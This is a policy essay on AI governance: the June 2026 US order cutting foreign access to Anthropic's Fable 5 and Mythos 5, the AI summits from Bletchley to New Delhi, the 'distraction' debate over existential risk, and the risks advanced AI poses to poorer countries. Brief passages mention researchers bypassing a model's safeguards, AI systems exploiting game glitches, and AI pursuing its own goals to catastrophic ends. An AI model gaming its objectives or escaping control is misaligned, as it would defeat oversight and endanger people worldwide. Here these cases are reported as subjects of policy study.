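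In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published by the state-owned Global Times, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accuses Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" that would split the market in two. He has a point about the cost of meeting two sets of standards. But WAICO will also work on standards, and if its members adopt Chinese ones while the American coalition adopts others, China will have helped to split the market.

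### The order on Anthropic's models

The letter was only a draft. In June the United States had actually cut off foreign users, although for less than three weeks.

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two new Claude models built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefense.

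Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order the company received on June 12. The order suspended access to two Anthropic models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. It did not affect Anthropic's other models. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone.

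The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. If that conclusion is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere.

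Americans got Mythos 5 back first. On June 26 the government approved access for a set of American organizations, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls altogether on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, when Fable 5 became available worldwide. A license is "no longer required" for either model, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

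The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that it probably rested on a 2018 law under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export license. The department has often used that power over chip sales to China, but the article calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

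The government's caution affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. DW reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to The National, Helberg defended the administration's "very careful, deliberate approach" to releases as a way to protect friends and partners from attack. That is a respectable reason, because a model that finds flaws in software could do a lot of damage in a country with weak cyberdefenses, and such countries might well want someone to check it first.

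But the order undermines the idea that governance can be local. The US government was regulating a company within its borders, as Kratsios recommends, yet its decision affected users in every country where the models were sold. Without international oversight, Washington decided for all of them, published no reasons and gave foreign governments no way to object.

### Speed and dependence

Supporters of bilateral deals can argue, probably correctly, that these deals bring working technology sooner than the UN would. The UN's advisory bodies have no chips to distribute, and the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed depends on donors. A minister who wants software for rural clinics next year would do better to approach an American or Chinese embassy. But the evidence so far is mostly announcements. A fair comparison would need figures for what each side has delivered and how many people still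 use it a year later.

Getting a tool sooner can also be worth some risk of losing access to it. Suppose a hospital network can have an American diagnostic tool now, or wait two years for one that comes with international guarantees. If it takes the tool now and loses it for 19 days, as happened to users of Fable 5, it loses less than 3 percent of the two years it gained. That is a good trade if the staff can go back to their old methods for three weeks, but a much worse one if the hospital has let its radiologists go.

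The supplier's leverage may be a bigger problem than the outage. If a supplier can cut off a country's tax system or hospitals, it can raise its prices, and its government can ask for favors, without carrying out a threat. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, concludes from the June order that Europeans can lose access to advanced AI "at a stroke". Europe at least has a large market and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines the world's chipmakers need. Emrys Schoemaker argues in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) that a state without such advantages faces a starker choice, to "accept this patron or that one".

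Schoemaker also describes a proposal that would increase this dependence. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that AI companies fund a standards body, answerable to the US government, to vet frontier models before they reach the American market. Other countries might benefit from the tests but would have no say in what counted as safe. The body could be good at catching models that help with cyberattacks and still miss one that gives dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya.

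A government that buys American or Chinese technology can still regulate it and attend the UN's Global Dialogue, so the usual objection that bilateral deals make countries give up oversight and become dependent is too simple. Global governance would not end dependence, because a country without chip factories will import chips whatever the UN does, but international rules could make dependence less dangerous. Governments could agree, for example, to give notice before cutting off a model, to state their reasons and to exempt hospitals. The United States would presumably reserve the right to act at once in an emergency, but even a rule with that exception would have helped many users in June.

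Buyers can get some of this protection without a treaty. Cai and Guan recommend putting "non-lock-in" clauses in agreements with foreign suppliers. Such a clause might let a ministry export its data in a standard format, or require the supplier to keep a service running while the ministry finds a replacement. The ministry could also keep an open-weight model in reserve, though the model will fall behind if new versions stop becoming available. AsiaOne reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in the DigiChina collection that it is unclear whether the idea is motivated by fear of unsafe AI or of leaking know-how.

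### Pooling capacity by region

Small buyers rarely get good terms, and a supplier can easily refuse a special clause for a country that accounts for a tiny part of its sales. Schoemaker therefore proposes that poorer countries work together by region and pool what capacity they have. Cai and Guan similarly propose that countries recognize each other's regulatory sandboxes and testing tools.

Countries could save a lot by sharing this work, as several small Caribbean states do with an aviation regulator. Suppose a team that can test medical AI properly costs $4 million a year. Few governments in East Africa would pay that alone, but if the eight members of the East African Community shared the team, each would pay $500,000. A developer would need to pass only one set of tests to sell in all eight countries. The countries could also collect language data together, since Swahili is spoken in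 several of them, and negotiate a single contract for computing power.

Something similar already works for vaccines. Latin American and Caribbean governments have bought them jointly through the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s, and small countries get prices they could not negotiate themselves. But vaccines are fairly uniform products, and no member has to host the factory. Governments would argue over who got the shared data center and its jobs. They would also have to trust the host with their data and the center's power supply, which would be hard for neighbors such as Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

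Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate only loosely, on particular problems such as the cost of computing power, open models and local-language data, because these countries differ too much to act as a bloc. India and Brazil can bargain for themselves. Most African Union members put development first, while many Pacific island states depend on rules that UNESCO or regional bodies have drafted for them.

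Competition between the United States and China could make even loose cooperation harder. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed up to WAICO. All six are members of ASEAN, with which Xi has promised to build an AI center. If the State Department sent its letter and considered that center a "duplicative" initiative, Singapore and the Philippines might have to stay out of a project run by their own regional organization.

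## The Bletchley Park summit and the charge of distraction

Critics were complaining that fear of AI crowds out other subjects before the complaint appeared in American speeches. They did so loudly in 2023, when the British government invited about 100 people to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. If talk of existential risk has ever pushed development off an international agenda, it probably did so at that summit.

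### The agenda and the guest list

The organizers deliberately kept the summit's scope narrow. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, they said they would focus on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They said this was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias or mass automation, which they thought national governments and existing forums such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process should handle.

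That division of labor suited Britain, which took part in all three. It was much less useful to the many countries outside the leading AI initiatives, including most of Africa, because they had few other places to raise those subjects.

The UK government's program for the first day had eight roundtables, four of them about risks. Three covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequality. If those four subjects had equal time, global inequality took up about a sixteenth of the discussion of risks. The other roundtables were about what companies, governments and scientists should do, and the day closed with a panel on AI in education. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

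The UK government's guest list named 27 other governments, including those of India, Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Of the 46 countries the UN then classed as least developed, only Rwanda was on the list. The list also included 46 academic and civil society organizations, two of them from Africa or Latin America: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Half of the 40 industry organizations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

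Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit statement published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. They called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", and welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap". But they set out an agenda only for frontier risk.

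The discussions were less apocalyptic than the summit's reputation. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could yet rule one out for future models. The group on international cooperation named three priorities for the next year, including sharing AI's benefits in ways that narrow global inequalities. On the summit's first day, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million program on AI for development, starting in Africa.

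### What the critics objected to

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes them calling the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wanted ministers to discuss police surveillance and people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or can't get a loan because of their postcode. The signatories included large trade union federations, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. AI Now was invited to the summit, so the exclusion was not total, but the unions had a good case because these systems were going to affect British workers and the Trades Union Congress, which helped organize the letter, had no place at the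 summit.

A *Nature* editorial had made a similar argument that June. The scholarly reply *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

None of the harms in the open letter was specific to poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the case for poorer countries more directly. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but objects to wealthy parties in the global North ranking them first. It argues that the immediate damage from misinformation, which Kenya had suffered before chatbots existed, would matter much more in the global South.

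### Three kinds of distraction

"Distraction" can mean at least three things here, and each needs its own evidence.

In the simplest version of the distraction charge, people who keep hearing about extinction may worry less about biased software or lost jobs, and politicians then feel less pressure to act. A researcher can test this by showing alarming stories to some people and not to others, then checking whether those who read the stories care less about present harms afterward.

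Another version of the charge is that work on extinction takes money and experts away from present harms and development. A ministry has a fixed budget, and a limited number of people know how to test a large model. Confirming this version would require evidence that a funder cut work on present harms or development to pay for work on extinction, or that a noticeable number of researchers left one field for the other. Growth in safety spending would not be enough, because the money might otherwise have gone to something unrelated.

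The agenda version of the distraction charge is about time at forums. A summit lasts only a few days, so ministers who spend an hour on loss of control can't spend it on electricity. Programs, guest lists and declarations show who got the time, but not what would have filled it otherwise. The best evidence for that is what happened at later summits, where existential risk got less attention.

### Less regulation or more

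People who call talk of existential risk a distraction disagree about what to do next. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, attacked the summit in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*. He argued that governments will not want to fund or use AI if they treat it as a threat to humanity's existence. He wrote that world leaders had held no comparable summit on using AI for health, education or sustainability, and that they found it easier to imagine machines destroying humanity than helping to "feed the poor". Kratsios later made a similar argument in New Delhi.

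Castro did not oppose safety work, and his proposal for the summit counts as voluntary global governance in this dispute. He wanted the United States to use the summit to win recognition for its new AI Safety Institute, which could produce shared definitions and testing methods.

His prediction about funding has held up poorly, since investment in AI grew enormously in the years after Bletchley, most of all in the United States. He also complained that Vice President Kamala Harris had warned of existential threats without any caveat. But in the same London speech, she said that present harms also feel existential to the people who suffer them. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby counts her among those urging governments to focus on near-term risks.

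Critics on the other side want more regulation, aimed at harms that are already happening and at the companies responsible. A group of civil society participants at Bletchley made this case in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then to require independent testing, make companies liable for harm and let regulators punish them. They wrote that companies should not "mark their own homework". Their position is compatible with existential risk being real, since they called this work "critical groundwork" for any later dangers. That may be why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, signed as well.

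The two camps disagree about how fear affects regulation. Castro expects frightened governments to regulate too much, while AI Now expects companies to make voluntary promises about distant dangers and so avoid binding rules on the products they sell today. The summits have fit AI Now's prediction better, since their firmest result was a set of voluntary company commitments. In an essay published a month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute and two partner organizations wrote that such voluntary regimes can create "the illusion of progress". Still, talk of extinction evidently did not prevent the EU from adopting its binding AI Act in 2024, at the height of the alarm. The act covers present harms as well as the most capable models.

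The camps would also give a poorer country very different advice. Castro would tell it to adopt AI quickly. AI Now and its partners warn that some plans for AI in development "read like sales pitches", and that their promoters rarely explain who will bear the costs or keep the profits. So a health minister who agrees that talk of existential risk is a distraction still has to decide whether the neglected problem is too little AI or too little control over it.

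### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

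Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group saw only stories about existential risk, another only stories about immediate harms, and the third only stories about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. The researchers then asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

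The frightening headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised estimates of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

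One result fits the charge of distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The June study deserves more weight because it was larger, but it also used a different design. In May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. Reading the full list of immediate harms may have brought those harms back to mind.

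*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a 2025 commentary, overstates the experiments' findings by taking them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

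One reason for that caution is that reading five headlines and answering questions minutes later is different from living through a year of alarming news. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one free hour has to choose between them. Everyone in the experiments lived in the United States or Britain. A Nigerian might react differently, perhaps because she has more reason to worry about the misuse of AI in elections, or because discussing extinction seems indulgent when the power is out. And the immediate harms in the experiments were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not shortages of electricity or computing power, so the results can't settle whether fear of extinction makes people care less about development.

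### The argument in premises

Philosophers have examined the reasoning as well as the data. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual argument from articles and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
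2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They agree that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear, and that the money could in any case also support work on present harms. They agree that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to the executives' existing power and wealth. They think warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI companies now.

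They find less evidence for the other two effects. Google, for example, responded quickly when Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, because the failure embarrassed it. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also deny that the second premise holds in general, because attention is not always zero-sum. Independent testing, for instance, could catch both biased and dangerous models. But they concede that "some" distraction is possible. Removing bias from training data may greatly reduce discrimination but do nothing about loss of control, so a laboratory with one spare team has to choose which problem to work on.

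One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Their reasoning is careful, but they often rely on one or two examples. A few California bills can't show how legislators in general divide their time. Critics could also drop the causal claim about hype and executives and instead count the sessions at a summit.

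The paper is weakest on that point. It accepts that Bletchley emphasized existential risk but argues that this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison works for bias in a British loan application, which British law can deal with, but not for development. Governments at climate summits spend much of their time arguing about money for poorer countries, and at the Dubai summit a few weeks after Bletchley, they agreed to start a fund for climate damage. Nobody at Bletchley negotiated anything similar.

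### Money and expertise

Nobody has tested the claim about money and expertise as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested the one about attention, and the direct evidence is mixed. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, far more than most research groups on bias will ever receive. But funding for those groups continued. On the day the summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. That August, the Ford Foundation had given $1.3 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The grant was its largest to the group by then. Foundations plan their grants many months ahead, so these sums would not show a slow shift in priorities.

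The clearest example of a trade-off came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. A public body with scarce experts set aside a present harm to concentrate on more severe dangers. But it also started a team on criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and images of child abuse, which are also present harms. The government was trying to get on with a new American administration that disliked talk of bias, so fear of extinction was at most part of the reason for the change.

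Neither camp says much about the possibility that AI safety could compete with development for donors' money. Open Philanthropy, one of the organizations on the Bletchley guest list, funded both AI safety and health programs in poor countries. For a donor like that, a dollar spent studying loss of control could have bought malaria nets, but so could a dollar spent on anything else. A critic who claims that AI safety took money from poorer countries would need evidence that such donors cut their health budgets to pay for it.

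### What replaced safety at the summits

The charge that existential risk crowded other topics off the agenda is at least partly true of Bletchley, where the hosts chose to give three of the four roundtables on risk to frontier dangers. But critics also assumed that present harms and development would fare better if summits spent less time on extinction, and the next three summits tested that assumption.

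| Summit | Frontier risk | Development | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Main subject | Brief support for building capacity | £80 million program, starting in Africa |
| Seoul, 2024 | Company promises on risk limits | "Inclusivity" one of three themes | No large fund |
| Paris, 2025 | Part of one workstream in five | Call to narrow inequalities | $400 million for public-interest AI; about $100 billion of private investment in France |
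| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent from the declaration | Main theme | More than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges in India |

Safety remained a focus of the summits at first. In Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda but also got the most specific safety promises of the series. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) lists the Chinese startup Zhipu AI among the companies that made them, alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to cooperate through a network of safety institutes.

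The larger change came in Paris. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the summit's five workstreams as public goods, the labor market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), written before the Paris meeting, had recommended that the summits keep the governance of advanced AI as their core, or at least as a core track, but the hosts did not take that advice. Safety was covered mainly in documents prepared elsewhere. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Britain's AI minister looked forward to seeing the report showcased in New Delhi, but the leaders' declaration there did not mention frontier AI.

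Extinction had left the agenda by the New Delhi summit, but present harms did not take its place. Amnesty International complained afterwards that governments had made no concrete commitments on predictive policing, biometric surveillance or automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Two of those three issues had already appeared in the open letter that Amnesty signed in 2023. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public.

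The New Delhi summit was open to the public and recorded 600,000 participants, but Brookings reports that civil society groups were still missing from the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. The organizers had also scheduled the summit over the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Fear of extinction can't explain any of this. A likelier cause is that host governments wanted company executives to come and invest, and had little to gain from giving the executives' critics a prominent role.

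Development fared better at the New Delhi summit than at Bletchley, but mostly in words and attendance. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), compared with 28 at Bletchley. India, which wanted to speak for the global South, put development at the center of the program. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) welcomes the wider participation but finds the commitments thin, with investment "outshining any binding agreements".

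The largest sums went to the hosts. IAPS describes the $250 billion announced in India as part of a trend that began in Paris, of hosts using the summit to attract investment. India is a developing country, so the investment is a gain for development of a kind, but a data center in Mumbai does little for a country like Malawi. Paris raised $400 million for Current AI, a public-interest initiative, which is less than a five-hundredth of the Indian figure. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a critique from the global South, says some commentators saw Paris as a "win" for the development agenda. It compares the New Delhi outcome to the French one, where the lasting result was private money for the host.

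Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the hosts changed, AI became a much bigger business, and Trump returned to office. Any of these changes could have kept present harms and development from gaining more at the summits. But if existential risk had been the main obstacle, both issues should have made more solid gains once it left the agenda. Castro got most of what he had asked for, a summit about speeding up innovation and adoption. AI Now and its allies got very little, and by 2026 they were wondering whether the summits themselves had become a distraction from campaigns at home.

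Research ICT Africa objects that global safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections in its region. Dropping the subject of safety would not address this objection, because the organisation wants a broader safety agenda that holds developers accountable for those harms from a system's design through to its use. It also notes that Seoul strengthened cooperation between safety institutes and Paris produced a coalition on AI and the environment, while New Delhi created no new coalition of middle powers to carry its development agenda forward.

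## The case for catastrophic risk made for poorer countries

Several African researchers argue that poorer countries have more to fear from advanced AI than rich ones do. People who call catastrophic risk a distraction often assume that it worries only rich countries. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, co-wrote two of the main papers. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) considers what countries such as India could do to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) explains why such countries should want to prevent one. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), a Brookings article, argues that safety also helps poorer countries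 to innovate.

The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it seems, because Abungu and Adan each worked on two of them and Abungu is also affiliated with a Cambridge University center that studies existential risk. Still, several of the writers come from the countries concerned, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as an obsession of rich countries.

### Exposure without control

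Officials can inspect most imported technology at a port or turn it away, but AI usually arrives over the internet. Abungu and colleagues point out that people can get around a national ban with a virtual private network, as they do in China, and that the data centers running the AI may be in another country. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. They overlooked at least one close example, because in July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority had made Meta suspend its use of Brazilians' posts to train AI. But Brazil, with more than 200 million people, is too big for Meta to ignore. Meta could much more easily leave Malawi than change a product to suit the Malawian government.

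The local governance that Kratsios calls for is poorly suited to this kind of danger. If a laboratory in California loses control of a model, or a terrorist uses the model to make a virus, the only local authorities that could have prevented it are American.

*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young activists from the campaign group Encode, supports the same point with older examples. One is the contaminated Chinese milk that made about 300,000 children ill in 2008, but it is a poor example because nearly all of those children lived in China and other countries could ban the milk. Toxic waste is a better one. In the 1980s companies in rich countries shipped it to poorer countries with weak laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. African governments thought the convention was too weak and agreed on their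 own import ban in 1991. They wanted international rules because national ones had failed to protect them. An AI company might similarly test a risky system in a country where nobody would check it.

Abungu and colleagues expected AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people ("highly capable AI") within five to ten years of 2024. They describe six ways it could harm poorer countries, but the evidence for them is uneven. The firmest evidence is about culture, where the harm may be unfair but is not catastrophic. Researchers have found that language models' answers to psychological tests most resemble those of people in rich Western democracies. The evidence on repression includes reports of AI surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and many countries lack the courts or privacy laws to restrain it.

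The forecast of economic decline rests mostly on theory. Poorer countries have often grown by selling cheap labor, and Abungu and colleagues expect companies to take back work such as telemarketing and IT support once AI can do it for less. Their forecast about war rests partly on fact. Africa had more than 50 conflicts involving non-state groups in 2017, and foreign governments have reportedly supplied drones for some of the continent's wars, so a militia would not need its own engineers to get AI weapons. But Abungu and colleagues are guessing about how much deadlier those weapons would make the wars.

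The most extreme danger is that AI systems pursue goals of their own and cause mass death or extinction. The paper's evidence for this consists of small-scale examples, such as systems that win a game by exploiting a glitch. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so it gives poorer countries no special reason to worry. But Abungu and colleagues think it would be particularly unjust if people in poorer countries died because of a technology that rich countries had built mainly for their own benefit, a moral claim one can accept without knowing how likely the disaster is.

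### Less capacity to absorb a shock

The same disaster can do more damage in a poorer country. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which led to a national emergency and cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP. The same gang had attacked Ireland's health service a year earlier, and Irish officials put the direct cost at about €100 million, or roughly 0.02 percent of GDP. The Irish figure leaves out lost output, so the true gap is smaller, but the remaining gap probably still reflects Ireland's greater wealth.

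Their figure for cybercrime can't be right either. They report that it cost African countries 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Africa's GDP was around $2.7 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion was about 0.15 percent of it.

Neither attack depended on advanced AI. The claim that AI will make such attacks more common is an inference, but the American government evidently takes it seriously, since it cut off Fable 5 over the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities.

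The general reasoning is sound, since a rich government can borrow cheaply in an emergency and hire specialists, while a poor one may have to take the money from schools or hospitals. But poverty can also offer some protection, because a cyberattack on a power grid does little harm to a village without electricity. Countries lose this protection as they put more services online, so it makes sense to build in safeguards as they adopt AI rather than afterward.

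None of this requires a global body. The United States gave Costa Rica $25 million in 2023 to strengthen its cyberdefenses. But a country can't count on such help in a worldwide catastrophe, when donors would have emergencies of their own.

### What poorer countries can bargain with

If governments can't keep the danger out, they need some influence over the companies and countries that create it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan look for that influence in the AI supply chain and in diplomacy.

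The best example Abungu, Malonza and Adan give from the supply chain is computing. In 2023 researchers estimated that only 325 to 1,400 data centers in the world were large enough to house an AI supercomputer. India had a state supercomputer ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft each planned to build more than a gigawatt of capacity there. Abungu and colleagues want governments in this position to require reports of large training runs, inspect data centers at random and make private operators check who their customers are. The investment pledged in New Delhi makes this more realistic for India. However, they thought the United States was unlikely to restrict India's access to the best chips, but the diffusion framework did so in January 2025. A government competing to attract a data center may also be reluctant to inspect it, since the company can build elsewhere.

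Abungu, Malonza and Adan's proposal for data labeling could backfire. Companies pay workers in countries such as Kenya to judge a model's answers, and use the judgments to train the model to be more helpful and less harmful. They suggest raising the workers' minimum wage and taxing the industry, so that building highly capable AI becomes more expensive. Better pay may be good in itself. But this training is one of the main ways of making models safer, so a tax on it would make that safety work more expensive too. They assume that companies would rather build less than release a badly behaved model. A company in a hurry might instead buy less labeling, or move the work to another country.

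India also has many programmers who can adapt open-weight models. By one count, its developers contributed 24 percent of the AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, compared with 14 percent for Americans. Other governments therefore have a reason to want India in any agreement, because a rule that Indian developers could ignore would fail to cover many of the people able to adapt these models.

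The diplomatic argument relies on past negotiations. In 2001 African governments struggling with AIDS, supported by countries such as Brazil and India, got World Trade Organization members to confirm that governments could license cheaper copies of patented drugs. A later decision let countries without drug factories import these copies. In 2015 India led poorer countries in demanding that rich ones make deeper cuts in emissions, and under the Paris Agreement developed countries should take the lead.

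These victories show that poorer countries can win exemptions for themselves. To prevent an AI catastrophe, they would have to get powerful countries to accept restrictions, which is harder. Abungu, Malonza and Adan also credit the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly poorer countries, with making the Non-Proliferation Treaty much more democratic. Yet the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers still have their weapons.

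Poorer countries could also use their bargaining power to weaken safety rules. Abungu, Malonza and Adan worried in 2023 that governments would come to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for development. They might then support looser international rules, relax their privacy laws and compete to host the training of risky models. Kratsios made much the same case for AI's importance to development to governments in New Delhi. Their paper recommends training conferences where officials can learn about the dangers, which seems a weak response when governments are being offered chips and loans.

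Countries such as Malawi have little of this leverage on their own. Most of the paper's examples come from India and Singapore, and Singapore is richer than most of Europe.

### Trust as a condition of adoption

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that people adopt a new technology when they believe it will work reliably and not harm them. For example, they say that M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, succeeded because of its security and the institutions behind it. Podar and colleagues cite research finding that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, about 2 percent of Kenya's total, out of poverty. This is good evidence that adopting a technology can help development, but it doesn't show that safety rules led people to adopt M-PESA.

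M-PESA's history also gives some support to people who favor light regulation. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007, before the country had a law on mobile payments, and wrote detailed rules later. But it insisted on safeguards, and the operator kept customers' money in a trust account at a bank. The regulator thus protected users against the most obvious danger without delaying the service for years.

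The article's other example, the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, has a similar problem. The plant cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity, which Wiaterek and colleagues blame on a failure to consider local risks. But the government shelved it in 1986, after the fall of President Marcos and the Chernobyl accident, amid accusations of corruption. An opponent of safety rules could just as easily argue that the country wasted a finished power station out of fear.

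Surveys suggest that a lack of trust in AI isn't what holds poorer countries back. Abungu and colleagues cite one in which people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. Abungu and colleagues see this trust as a weakness, because people who think of an AI system as a friend or an authority are easier to manipulate. Wiaterek and colleagues see it as an advantage that good safeguards can build on. Both could be right. If people already trust AI, safeguards will do little to win them over, but may prevent the kind of failure that puts people off AI for years.

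This argument is mostly about the safety of ordinary products. A clinic needs to know that its software gives the right dose, and a national regulator can check that. M-PESA's success is very weak evidence for or against having an international body oversee frontier AI.

### The formal case for accepting risk

So far the argument has been about how much danger poorer countries face. Even a serious danger may be worth accepting if the reward is large enough, and the economist Charles Jones has worked out when it would be. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, assumes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year but also carries a yearly risk *d* of human extinction. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

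u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / d

Here *c* is what a person consumes in a year, u(c) is the benefit of that consumption, and u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because Jones puts the value of a year of life at around $250,000 and average yearly consumption at around $40,000.

Suppose that *g* is 10 percent and *d* is 1 percent, so the right side is 10. Another year of AI gives the American extra consumption worth 0.1 of what she consumes now. It also carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times what she consumes, which is an expected loss of 0.06. The gain is larger, so she should continue. But as she gets richer, another dollar matters less to her and staying alive matters more, so she should stop when a year of her life is worth ten years of consumption.

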